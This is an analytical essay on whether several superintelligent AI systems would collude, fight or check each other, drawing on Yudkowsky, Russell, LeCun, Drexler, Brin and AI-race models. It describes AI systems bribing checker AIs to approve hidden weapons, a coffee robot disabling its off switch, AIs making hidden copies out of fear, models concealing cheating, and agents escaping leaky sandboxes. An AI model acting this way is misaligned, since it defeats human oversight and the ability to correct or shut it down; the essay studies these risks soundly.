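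Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and argues that superintelligent systems would cooperate even if their goals had nothing in common. His essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that people are not on course to make it safe on the first attempt that matters, though he does not claim that doing so is impossible in principle. In his view, a world containing 20 superintelligences and humanity would naturally end up with the 20 cooperating with each other but not with people. Each could study the others' code to work out whether they would keep a promise, but people could not understand the code and so could not take part.

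Yudkowsky concludes that setting such systems to watch each other would fail. If one AI wanted to fill the universe with staples and another with paperclips, people might ask the staple-maker to design a machine and the paperclip-maker to check the design for hidden dangers. The staple-maker could hide a weapon in the design and commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let it through. If the paperclip-maker could verify that commitment, it would gain far more by approving the weapon than by reporting it. Neither system would have to like the other or share its aims. They could fight for the whole universe instead, but each might prefer a guaranteed half to the risk of getting nothing.

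Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he gives the book's conclusion that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone on the planet will most likely die. Yudkowsky argues that having several superintelligences instead of one would not save people.

### The problem of trust between machines

Critics of this reasoning point out that AI systems with different owners have no special reason to unite and would find it hard to trust each other. Each company wants its systems to serve it, and will use other AI systems to make sure that they do. Companies also keep the workings of their models secret from competitors, so one company's model would not normally be able to inspect another's.

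Even an AI with access to another AI's internals might not learn much from them. Soares himself explains to Mounk that developers grow modern AI rather than build it. An automatic process adjusts trillions of numbers until the model works, so no single line of code is responsible for a particular action. This is a serious problem for people who want to control AI, and also a problem for an AI that wants to know whether another AI will keep its word. Yudkowsky's argument requires AI systems to understand each other much better than anyone understands them today.

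A more general version of the objection is that whatever helps AI systems trust each other should also help people catch them. If AI systems conspired by email, as Karnofsky suggests, an investigator could pose as another AI and ask about the plan, or the company could read the messages. If a test could reliably show whether an AI was telling the truth, its owners would be the first to use it. It may be inconsistent to imagine that AI systems could easily check each other's honesty but people could not check it at all.

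Defenders of the takeover argument reply that this assumes oversight will work, which researchers do not agree on. Christiano expects people to soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, and to depend on AI systems to review other AI systems. In an interview for BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he warned that this reliance brings its own risks. Even if a test of honesty existed, it might be too complicated for people to use without help from the systems they wanted to test. Two AI systems might also avoid having to read each other by designing a third system together, checking every part of it and giving it the power to enforce their agreement.

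Critics can reply that people will use the same advances to build better tools for inspecting AI. The outcome depends on whether those tools improve faster than the systems' ability to hide things from them. Nobody has shown that AI systems from rival companies can verify each other's promises by inspection, so Yudkowsky's bargain remains speculation about machines far more capable than today's. Christiano's scenario begins with copies of one model at one company, and the objection is much less reassuring there. These copies have the same owner and training, and can often share files and messages as part of their work.

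### Attack out of fear

In most of these accounts, AI systems harm people because people are in the way or own things the systems could use. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2019), in *The problem of superintelligence*, suggests a different motive. He expects superintelligence to pose the political problem of how intelligent agents that can hurt each other can live together in peace. He argues that most writers instead treat it as the technological problem of controlling what the machine does, and he warns that trying to control a superintelligence could cause the catastrophe the controllers hoped to prevent.

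Suppose an AI has no interest in harming anyone and has all the electricity it needs. People can still shut it down, and they are nervous because it could do them great harm, so they install a faster off switch and place explosives in the data centre. These precautions are sensible from their point of view, but they give the AI much more to fear. It makes hidden copies of itself, which people discover and take as proof that they were right to worry. Both sides now have a reason to attack first, even though each might have been content to leave the other alone.

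The best response depends on why an AI would attack. Tighter control makes people safer from an AI that does not care about them, but it could provoke an attack from one that fears them. In that case, people might be better off finding ways to assure the AI that they will not destroy it. Christiano describes models that respond to penalties by hiding their cheating, which is a mild example of control making matters worse. But hiding the cheating protected their scores, so there is no need to suppose that they feared for their existence.

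Two AI systems that could destroy each other would be just as vulnerable, so this kind of fear could also arise between them, and the writer A. Nobody predicts war between AI systems for much the same reason. Totschnig's argument supports the view that people are the likelier target only while people are the ones who can shut AI systems off. Mutual vulnerability also gives both sides a reason to negotiate, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein has used the theory of bargaining between states to examine when AI systems and people would fail to reach a deal.

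### Whether people or machines make better partners

A group of AI copies that spread fast enough could take over without making a deal with anyone. But when several AI systems have comparable power, takeover is the greater danger only if they find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. Otherwise, a system planning a takeover would have to expect its rivals to side with people against it, or to attack it during the attempt. Systems that could not trust anyone might fight each other and people at the same time.

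For now, people are valuable partners because AI systems depend on them for electricity and chips. They also have courts that enforce contracts, and thousands of years of recorded behaviour from which an AI could judge how people treat those they depend on. An AI that joined another AI against people would give all this up for a promise it might be unable to check.

AI systems may find it hard to make deals with people, who are slow to negotiate and cannot easily bind their successors. One government could promise never to shut down a system, and the next could shut it down anyway. People also have no good way to tell whether an AI means what it promises, so they may refuse a deal that the AI would have kept. People's value as partners also depends on machines being unable to do their work. Once robots can run the power stations and chip factories, AI systems would lose much less by leaving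 people out of a deal.

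## The argument that intelligence alone does not produce war

Both cases so far assume that AI systems would want power badly enough to fight for it, against each other or against people. Some scientists think this assumption generalises from humans alone. They argue that people fight for dominance because of how they evolved, and that a machine could be far more intelligent than any person without wanting to rule anyone.

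### Where the urge to dominate comes from

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence provides the means, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. In animals, goals came from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce, so intelligence and the pursuit of dominance went together. Zador and LeCun think this is why people assume that intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

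Intelligent animals do not all seek dominance, as they would if intelligence created the urge. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males of the same species often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

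The argument's last premise is that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that human intelligence just happens to have come out of a competitive process. He has also accused people who predict conquering machines of projecting the psychology of alpha males onto intelligence, and says they seldom imagine an AI that can solve any problem and has no interest in conquest.

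The animal examples support their premise well, since a few clever animals that don't seek dominance are enough to refute the idea that intelligence always makes animals seek it. The premise about evolution is weaker. Hendrycks argues that competition between AI systems could work like natural selection. Language models also learn from human writing, and could pick up some of the habits of a species that did evolve.

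Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that intelligence alone is not enough to cause aggression. A system with no urge to dominate might still fight because it needs something another party controls, or because its owner orders it to. Zador and LeCun accept the second possibility. They expect people to use AI in weapons, and say that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command.

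The argument also doesn't show which danger is greater. A machine without the urge to dominate has no more reason to subdue other machines than to subdue people, so the argument counts equally against AI takeover and against AI systems starting wars of their own. Zador and LeCun do worry more about military uses of AI than about a takeover, but that is because of how they expect people to use it.

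### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where other researchers challenged it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Elliot Olds, a commenter, objected first, arguing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down as an instrumental goal.

Stuart Russell reduced the point to a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action changes its situation, and some outcomes earn a reward. In Russell's version, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would have interfered.

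Suppose coffee is worth 1 point to the robot and the chance of being switched off is *p*. If the robot leaves the human alone, it gets 1 − *p* points on average. If it presses the button first, and pressing carries no penalty, it gets 1 point. Even when *p* is one in a thousand, the choice is between 0.999 and 1, so a robot designed only to maximize its score will press the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot any hatred, desire for power or instinct for self-preservation.

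The same reasoning applies between machines. If the human in the example were a second robot that might take the last of the coffee, the first robot would do best to disable it. The argument from instrumental goals therefore gives reason to worry again about both dangers, which the argument about evolution had made seem less likely.

Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan, since they might retaliate or might already have built "protector robots" to defend them. If an attack has a chance *q* of getting the robot destroyed before it fetches the coffee, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, which is better than 1 − *p* only when *q* is smaller than *p*. A weak robot should therefore leave people alone. But *q* presumably falls as robots become more capable, so Zador's objection is less reassuring about the robots that people have more reason to fear.

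Zador answered that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could ever switch off. Zador's robot would be less deadly than Russell's, but people can lose control of the world without anyone being killed.

### LeCun's answer and the dispute over safeguards

LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic, but he thought that anyone clever enough to build a superintelligent robot would know better than to give it such a crude objective, just as carmakers know better than to leave out the brakes. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker similarly mocks the idea that engineers who could design an all-powerful AI would put it in charge of the world without testing it.

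LeCun's first specific reply was that the robot has a reason to protect itself only until it has delivered the coffee, after which people can switch it off. This argument holds for errands, but many of the jobs companies most want to give AI, such as running a business, have no natural end.

He also proposed adding safeguards to the objective. If the robot lost 10 points for harming a person, pressing the button would score −9 instead of 1, so the robot would leave the human alone. This extra term solves Russell's example, but the robot could still lock the human out of the kitchen, so the objective would need another term to prevent that. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

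LeCun expected designers to miss some cases, but said any competent designer would include a way to correct the objective later. He thought this would be easier than correcting people, whose basic drives nobody can edit. However, a robot that cares only about fetching coffee would probably fetch less after people rewrote its objective. It would therefore have the same reason to prevent the rewriting as to prevent being switched off, unless its designers had found a way to make it accept correction.

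LeCun also argued that if the safeguards failed, people could exploit the physical weaknesses that any machine has. An attacker need not be cleverer than its target, he said, since a virus can kill a person. People could also protect themselves by building a second AI solely to fight the first. LeCun claimed that this specialist would win every time if it had similar computing power, and compared it to a police force with authority only over machines. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, understood Russell to be worried that these defenders would have weapons and could be misaligned too.

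LeCun argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less than built-in goals do, since otherwise orangutans would seek dominance too. The comparison isn't very convincing, because an orangutan stops looking for food once it has eaten enough, while a system told to make as much money as possible has no such stopping point.

The best test case in the exchange was Facebook, which LeCun said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. To him this showed that people notice bad side effects and fix them. Russell thought it proved his own point, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. Both were right about what happened. Facebook made the mistake and could correct it, partly because its software could not resist the change.

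By the end, LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to change it. He disagreed with Russell about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and that people could no longer correct. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that the more powerful a system is, the more harm a mistake can do and the less time people have to react.

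Bengio has since proposed a more drastic remedy. According to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a post on a personal blog, he said at a 2026 summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives. A system without goals would have no instrumental goals either. But people buy agents to get things done, so a developer who followed this advice would have to give up much of the market or find a safe way to turn predictions into actions.

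### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind about dominance. In February 2026 he told a conference in India that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige. He said machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired the desire into them, and added, "Of course, we won't do that" (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026).

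He now puts at least as much weight on a separate argument, that current AI is too limited to take over. In Paris in September, he said that large language models would not lead to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems were not smart enough to control humanity. He expects AI to improve gradually, in one field after another, so no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and rule over people. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports him saying that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because an AI would need to understand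 software to break into other computers.

This second argument could stop holding as AI improves. LeCun has no doubt that superintelligence will come, though by a different route, so in the long run his reassurance depends on what goals such machines would have and how well people design them. In 2019 he told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. That reply is already out of date, because by 2026 companies were selling agents that plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

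Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun also has "zero concerns" about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. He considers such incidents totally preventable. His explanation doesn't require AI to have an urge to dominate, but neither does Russell's argument, in which a coffee robot also does exactly what someone asked. OpenAI wanted its agents to do well on a hacking test, and nobody told them to attack an outside company.

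The incident weakens LeCun's claim that only incompetent designers would leave out adequate safeguards, because OpenAI is one of the world's leading developers. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the people building the most powerful systems are less competent than he assumed in his 2019 argument. The incident does not show that AI systems want to rule people.

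### The prisoner's dilemma

Pinker has also argued that greater intelligence may make people more peaceful. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he drew on experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. In experiments, players usually choose between cooperating and defecting, and earn points or money. With invented numbers, the payoffs might look like this:

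| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. When both follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

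Repeating the game can change the best choice. Suppose each round has a probability *d* of being followed by another, and B cooperates until A defects, then always defects. If A always cooperates, it can expect 3/(1 − *d*) points in total. If A defects from the start, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating gives A at least as many expected points as defecting when *d* is one-half or more. With a three-in-four chance of another round, A can expect 12 points from cooperating and 8 from defecting, but with a one-in-four chance it can expect 4 from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting.

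A player has to look beyond the immediate 5 points to see this, which is one reason to expect intelligence to help. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, collected results from repeated prisoner's dilemmas run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. There were 36 studies, according to *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017). Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

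These figures describe universities, not individual students. Universities with high scores may also have richer students, or students who trust each other more for some other reason. Jones found that the result held under various checks, but this kind of comparison cannot fully separate intelligence from other differences between universities.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had them play repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then became almost universal in the more intelligent group and declined in the other, as Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) reported in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.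 The groups differed slightly in how players responded to a partner's cooperation, and these differences added up over many rounds.

*cooperative smarts* (2015), a blog post about an early version of the research, quotes estimates of the strategies people used. Players with lower scores on a reasoning test used an "always defect" strategy more than 50 per cent of the time, while higher scorers' use of it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Higher scorers used two conditional strategies about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for lower scorers. One was to cooperate until the partner defected and then always defect, and the other was to copy the partner's previous move.

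However, the difference between the groups disappeared when Proto and colleagues made the game less likely to continue, so the more intelligent players were not simply nicer. Defecting in a short game and cooperating in a long one roughly maximizes a player's earnings. In a game played only once, intelligence may even reduce cooperation. About half of people cooperate in such games although defecting would earn them more, and *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports an experiment in which the more intelligent were less likely to cooperate. In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes the suspicion that intelligence helps defectors more than cooperators, because exploiting people takes trickery and deception. He cites Jones's results in reply, but those come from repeated games, where a cheated partner can retaliate.

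### From students to machines

Little of this carries over directly to AI. The forum post *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* objects that Jones's sample covers only humans, and that an AI need not share human motives. Even the least cooperative student in these experiments probably had some sense of fairness and some concern about what others would think. The experiments compare people who differ in intelligence but share these motives, so they can't show what intelligence does in a system without them. Games between AI models are better evidence about AI, although the models in them are still far from superintelligent.

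The logic of the repeated game probably does carry over to machines, since it depends on the payoffs and not on the players being human. A selfish machine that expected to deal with another machine many times would have a reason to cooperate with it. It would also have a reason to cheat when it knew a dealing was their last.

The argument is less reassuring when one side is much more capable than the other. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they learned how intelligent their partners were. The more intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower ability. In another game, where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome, though they gave way when the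 payoffs were more unequal. These players differed far less in ability than a superintelligence and a person would, but the findings are a reason to doubt that a very capable AI would treat people as it would treat an equal.

War also differs from the laboratory game because one side can eliminate the other. Suppose defecting destroyed the other player and the survivor could still earn 3 points a round alone. Attacking would then earn 5 points once and 3 in every later round, which beats cooperation's 3 points a round however long the game is likely to last. If the survivor could earn only 2 points a round alone, because it had lost a trading partner, peace would be the better choice whenever the chance of another round was above two-thirds. Two intelligent machines with these payoffs would have reason to keep the peace only if each earned more per round by cooperating than it could alone.

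## The argument that rival AI systems would protect people by checking each other

Two AI systems that would both lose by fighting have a reason to leave each other alone, but that doesn't give either of them a reason to protect people. Some writers think people could create one by making sure that several AI systems of similar strength gain from catching each other doing harm. A system that turned on people would then have to get past all the others. On this view, people should set up rivalry between AI systems, not fear it. Critch and Krueger count war between AI systems among the routes to extinction, but even they allow that the systems might check each other.

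### Brin, LeCun and Drexler

The science-fiction writer David Brin argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that only one method of restraining powerful people has ever worked, which is to make them compete under rules, as lawyers do in court and companies do in a market. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) complains that nearly every expert pictures advanced AI as a corporate slave, a blob that spreads everywhere or a single all-powerful machine. He would rather have separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name.

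Each AI system would keep what Brin calls a Soul Kernel in the memory of one particular computer, although most of its work could happen elsewhere. Customers and other AI systems could query the kernel to verify the system's identity, and refuse to deal with any system that lacked one. Brin wants the identity tied to hardware because a clever enough AI might forge a purely digital one. A system that misbehaved could lose its kernel and would then have to find another trusted host or operate without one. A system that exposed wrongdoing would gain memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin thinks this could keep working after AI had become too fast for human regulators, because the systems doing the checking would improve along with the systems they checked. He doesn't promise that it will work, but he argues that no other approach can.

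LeCun's version is simpler. He told TIME in January 2024 that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, smarter and better-behaved ones would take it down, as police and armies do with people. He summed this up as "my good AI against your bad AI". He wants developers to publish powerful models openly so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail behind. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reports that he argued for open models again at a United Nations event in 2026.

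The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that advanced AI has to consist of individuals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited task, that together could do anything a superintelligent agent could. His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, explains how such services might handle a big project, such as rebuilding a country's power grid. Several models would compete to propose plans, and others would look for flaws. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry out its parts, and other systems would watch the budget and report back. No component would need a goal beyond its own job, and one that gave dishonest advice would have to fool the models checking it as well as the people in charge.

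These proposals differ a good deal, but all of them depend to some extent on the same conditions.

### Comparable strength

AI systems can restrain a rival only if they are strong enough, alone or together, to stop it. Suppose three systems have strengths of 4, 3 and 3. The two weaker systems can beat the strongest by joining forces, so the strongest has a reason to behave. If the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, the weaker two lose even together, and each may do better by siding with the strongest.

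Drexler stresses that dominance is relative. An AI could be far more capable than any today and still dominate nobody if others had similar abilities. But he recognises that AI may speed up AI research so much that one developer pulls far ahead, especially if it keeps its best tools to itself.

The reward Brin proposes could also upset the balance. If AI systems receive processing power for informing on each other, the one that catches the most offenders will grow stronger than its peers, until they can no longer catch it.

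### A reward for exposing wrongdoing

For rival AI systems to keep each other in check, each has to gain more by reporting an offence than by keeping quiet. Suppose an AI receives 100 hours of computing time whenever people confirm its report, and the offender offers it 50 hours to stay silent. If people can confirm 80 per cent of true reports, reporting is worth 80 hours on average, which is more than the bribe. If they can confirm only 30 per cent, reporting is worth 30 hours and the AI gains more by taking the bribe. The share of true reports that people can confirm will probably fall as AI systems' plans become harder to follow. An AI might also invent offences to get a rival punished, and people would find it just as hard to recognise a false report.

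Other AI systems could judge the reports, but the judges would need a reason to be honest. Brin declines to design this court because, he says, he isn't clever enough to lay down justice for gods. That is reasonable, but the reward would encourage accurate reports only to the extent that the court judged them correctly.

In the 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives of systems too clever for people to control. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fakes and a detector learns to spot them. Bengio replied that such detectors tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a detector that never changes doesn't work, because the generator settles on one kind of fake. An AI might likewise settle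 on whatever kind of misconduct its checker misses, unless the checker kept learning.

### No collusion

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to make deals with each other that harm people. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this. He says collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder among many systems with different training, opposed objectives and few channels for messages, especially when a single defector can make the collusion fail. He adds that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build systems that are harder to coordinate, since diverse critics also catch honest mistakes.

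A group of diverse critics is more likely to expose a dangerous plan than a group of identical ones. Suppose ten critics examine such a plan and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 70 per cent, the same as with a single critic.

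Drexler's argument is convincing for the systems he has in mind, which answer questions one at a time and remember little between them. It is much less convincing for agents that keep memories, exchange messages and work together for days. Drexler's argument also counts against Brin's plan for a limited number of long-lived individuals that can identify each other and inspect each other's operations. These features are close to the conditions that Drexler lists as helping collusion. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players with lasting identities keep cooperating because they can punish cheats, but their cooperation need not benefit people outside the game.

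### Defence that can keep up with attack

Whether LeCun's specialised defender would beat a rogue AI every time depends on the weapon. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* points out that infecting people may be much easier than curing them. A defender might find a cure for a new virus within a month, but too late for the people who had already died. It would also have to be reliably on people's side, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Any limits that kept it safe might slow it down against an attacker without them.

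TIME's interviewer objected that attack is easier than defence. LeCun answered that, according to a RAND Corporation study, the models of the time did not make it easier to plan biological weapons. He conceded that future systems were "a different story", and those now include the systems of late 2026. The interviewer also objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which defenders would lack if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. This shows that a society can survive without disarming everyone, but an AI system, unlike a gun owner, could copy itself a million times.

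Drexler takes the problem more seriously and wants defences in place before dangerous agents exist. AI systems would test attacks and defences in simulations that favour the attackers. Governments or others would then build the winning defences on a generous scale and watch for anyone assembling the physical means to breach them. The plan depends on the defenders being able to start unopposed. Someone would also have to run the surveillance and defences, and a single body strong enough to do that worldwide would be close to the dominant power that mutual checking was supposed to prevent. Drexler acknowledges that his sketch leaves large questions of law and government open.

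### How smaller countries fared

In Brin's examples, such as courts and markets, a government enforces the rules. If AI systems became too powerful for any government to control, they would be more like sovereign states, which have no authority above them. States have often restrained each other through a balance of power, combining against any state that threatens to dominate.

Checking each other has worked fairly well for strong states. Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia were the great powers of Europe in 1815, and all five were still great powers a century later, with Prussia as the core of Germany.

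Rivalry between its neighbours did not protect Poland. By 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its gains alarmed Austria. Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three took land from Poland instead. Poland lost about 30 per cent of its territory, and its neighbours avoided a war with each other. They divided what was left in 1793 and 1795, and Poland was not independent again until 1918. The three powers had checked each other, since each made sure the others did not take too much. But they were guarding their own positions, so they had no objection to a loss that fell on the Poles.

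Rivals can also fight on other people's land. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but millions of people died in the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

Rivalry between powerful countries sometimes protects small ones. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because each preferred an independent Belgium to one under a rival's control. The guarantee held for 75 years. When Germany broke it in 1914, Britain entered the war, but Belgium was still occupied for four years.

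For now, people are more like a great power than like Poland or Belgium, because they own the data centres and can shut AI systems down. To win their favour, an AI might well expose a rival's plot. This would change if AI became much stronger. *AI Survival Stories*, a set of replies to critics, argues that deterrence requires combatants of roughly comparable power, and doubts that humanity could deter a vastly more powerful AI. Brin's penalty of refusing to do business would stop working at about the same point, because it hurts only a system that needs the business. People would then have to hope for Belgium's position, in which each AI would rather leave them alone than let a rival take what they own. But two AI systems that wanted the same farmland could also divide it between them, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland.

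### One powerful system or many

Every additional powerful AI could be misaligned, and could start or join a war. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, adding more systems raises the chance that at least one is. But with several systems, disaster also requires the others to fail to stop the misaligned ones.

| Powerful systems | Chance that at least one is misaligned | Pairs that could fight | How often checks must succeed to be safer than one system |
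|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 19% | 1 | More than 47% of the time |
| 10 | 65% | 45 | More than 85% of the time |

The last column considers only misalignment. If there is also any risk of war between the systems, the checks have to work better. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because similar training could give all ten systems the same fault and leave no sound system to check the others.

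Defenders of rivalry reply that a single dominant AI would have no checks. If it were misaligned, nobody would be strong enough to correct it. Drexler adds that people could not agree on the values it should serve, and would not trust any system to run the world for them. He also expects that an attempt to install such a system would be hard to hide and would provoke powerful opponents to act first. Building a dominant AI to avoid war could therefore cause a war.

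One powerful AI system is therefore better than several if the main worry is AI conflict, but several are better if the main worry is a takeover by a misaligned system, as long as they would check each other. Whether or not a government merged its leading AI projects, it would reduce one danger and increase the other. Publishing powerful models is a similar choice, except that nobody can recall the copies. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun, whose main fear is centralised control, objects to keeping AI "under lock and key".

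People who expect the systems to collude have little reason to prefer twenty of them to one, and may prefer that nobody build any. Drexler favors building many limited services and no general agent capable of starting a war or taking over. But he thinks somebody probably will build such agents unless others actively prevent it, so people would have to decide how many to allow even if they followed his advice.

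## Competition between developers and states as the source of both dangers

Companies and governments are competing with each other as they decide how many powerful AI systems to build and how carefully to test them. Some writers think this competition matters more than anything about the AI systems themselves. A developer in a hurry has less time to find out whether its system is misaligned, which makes a takeover more likely. A government that fears its rivals gives AI systems weapons and the authority to use them, which makes a war between AI systems more likely. If these writers are right, slowing the race would reduce both dangers, and it would matter less which of the two is greater.

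*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this argument to the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues name three risks of racing to superintelligence: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new, and they think it could be far worse than the others. They discuss war between states and say little about AI systems fighting for goals of their own.

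### How a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition leads to carelessness. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

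Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution, it scores 0.5. B would gain nothing from A's victory, but it can beat A's score by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, which gives it nearly a 70 per cent chance of success. A then cuts its safety to retake the lead, B cuts again, and this continues until B has no precautions left. B now scores 1.2, and A can just stay ahead with a safety of 0.3. A wins and has a 70 per cent chance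 of causing a disaster, although it would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution.

With less enmity, the teams would stop cutting safety sooner. At *e* = 0.5, B values A's success half as much as its own. If A's safety is 0.6, letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which is also worth 0.3, so it has nothing to gain. The chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win.

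Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
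| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

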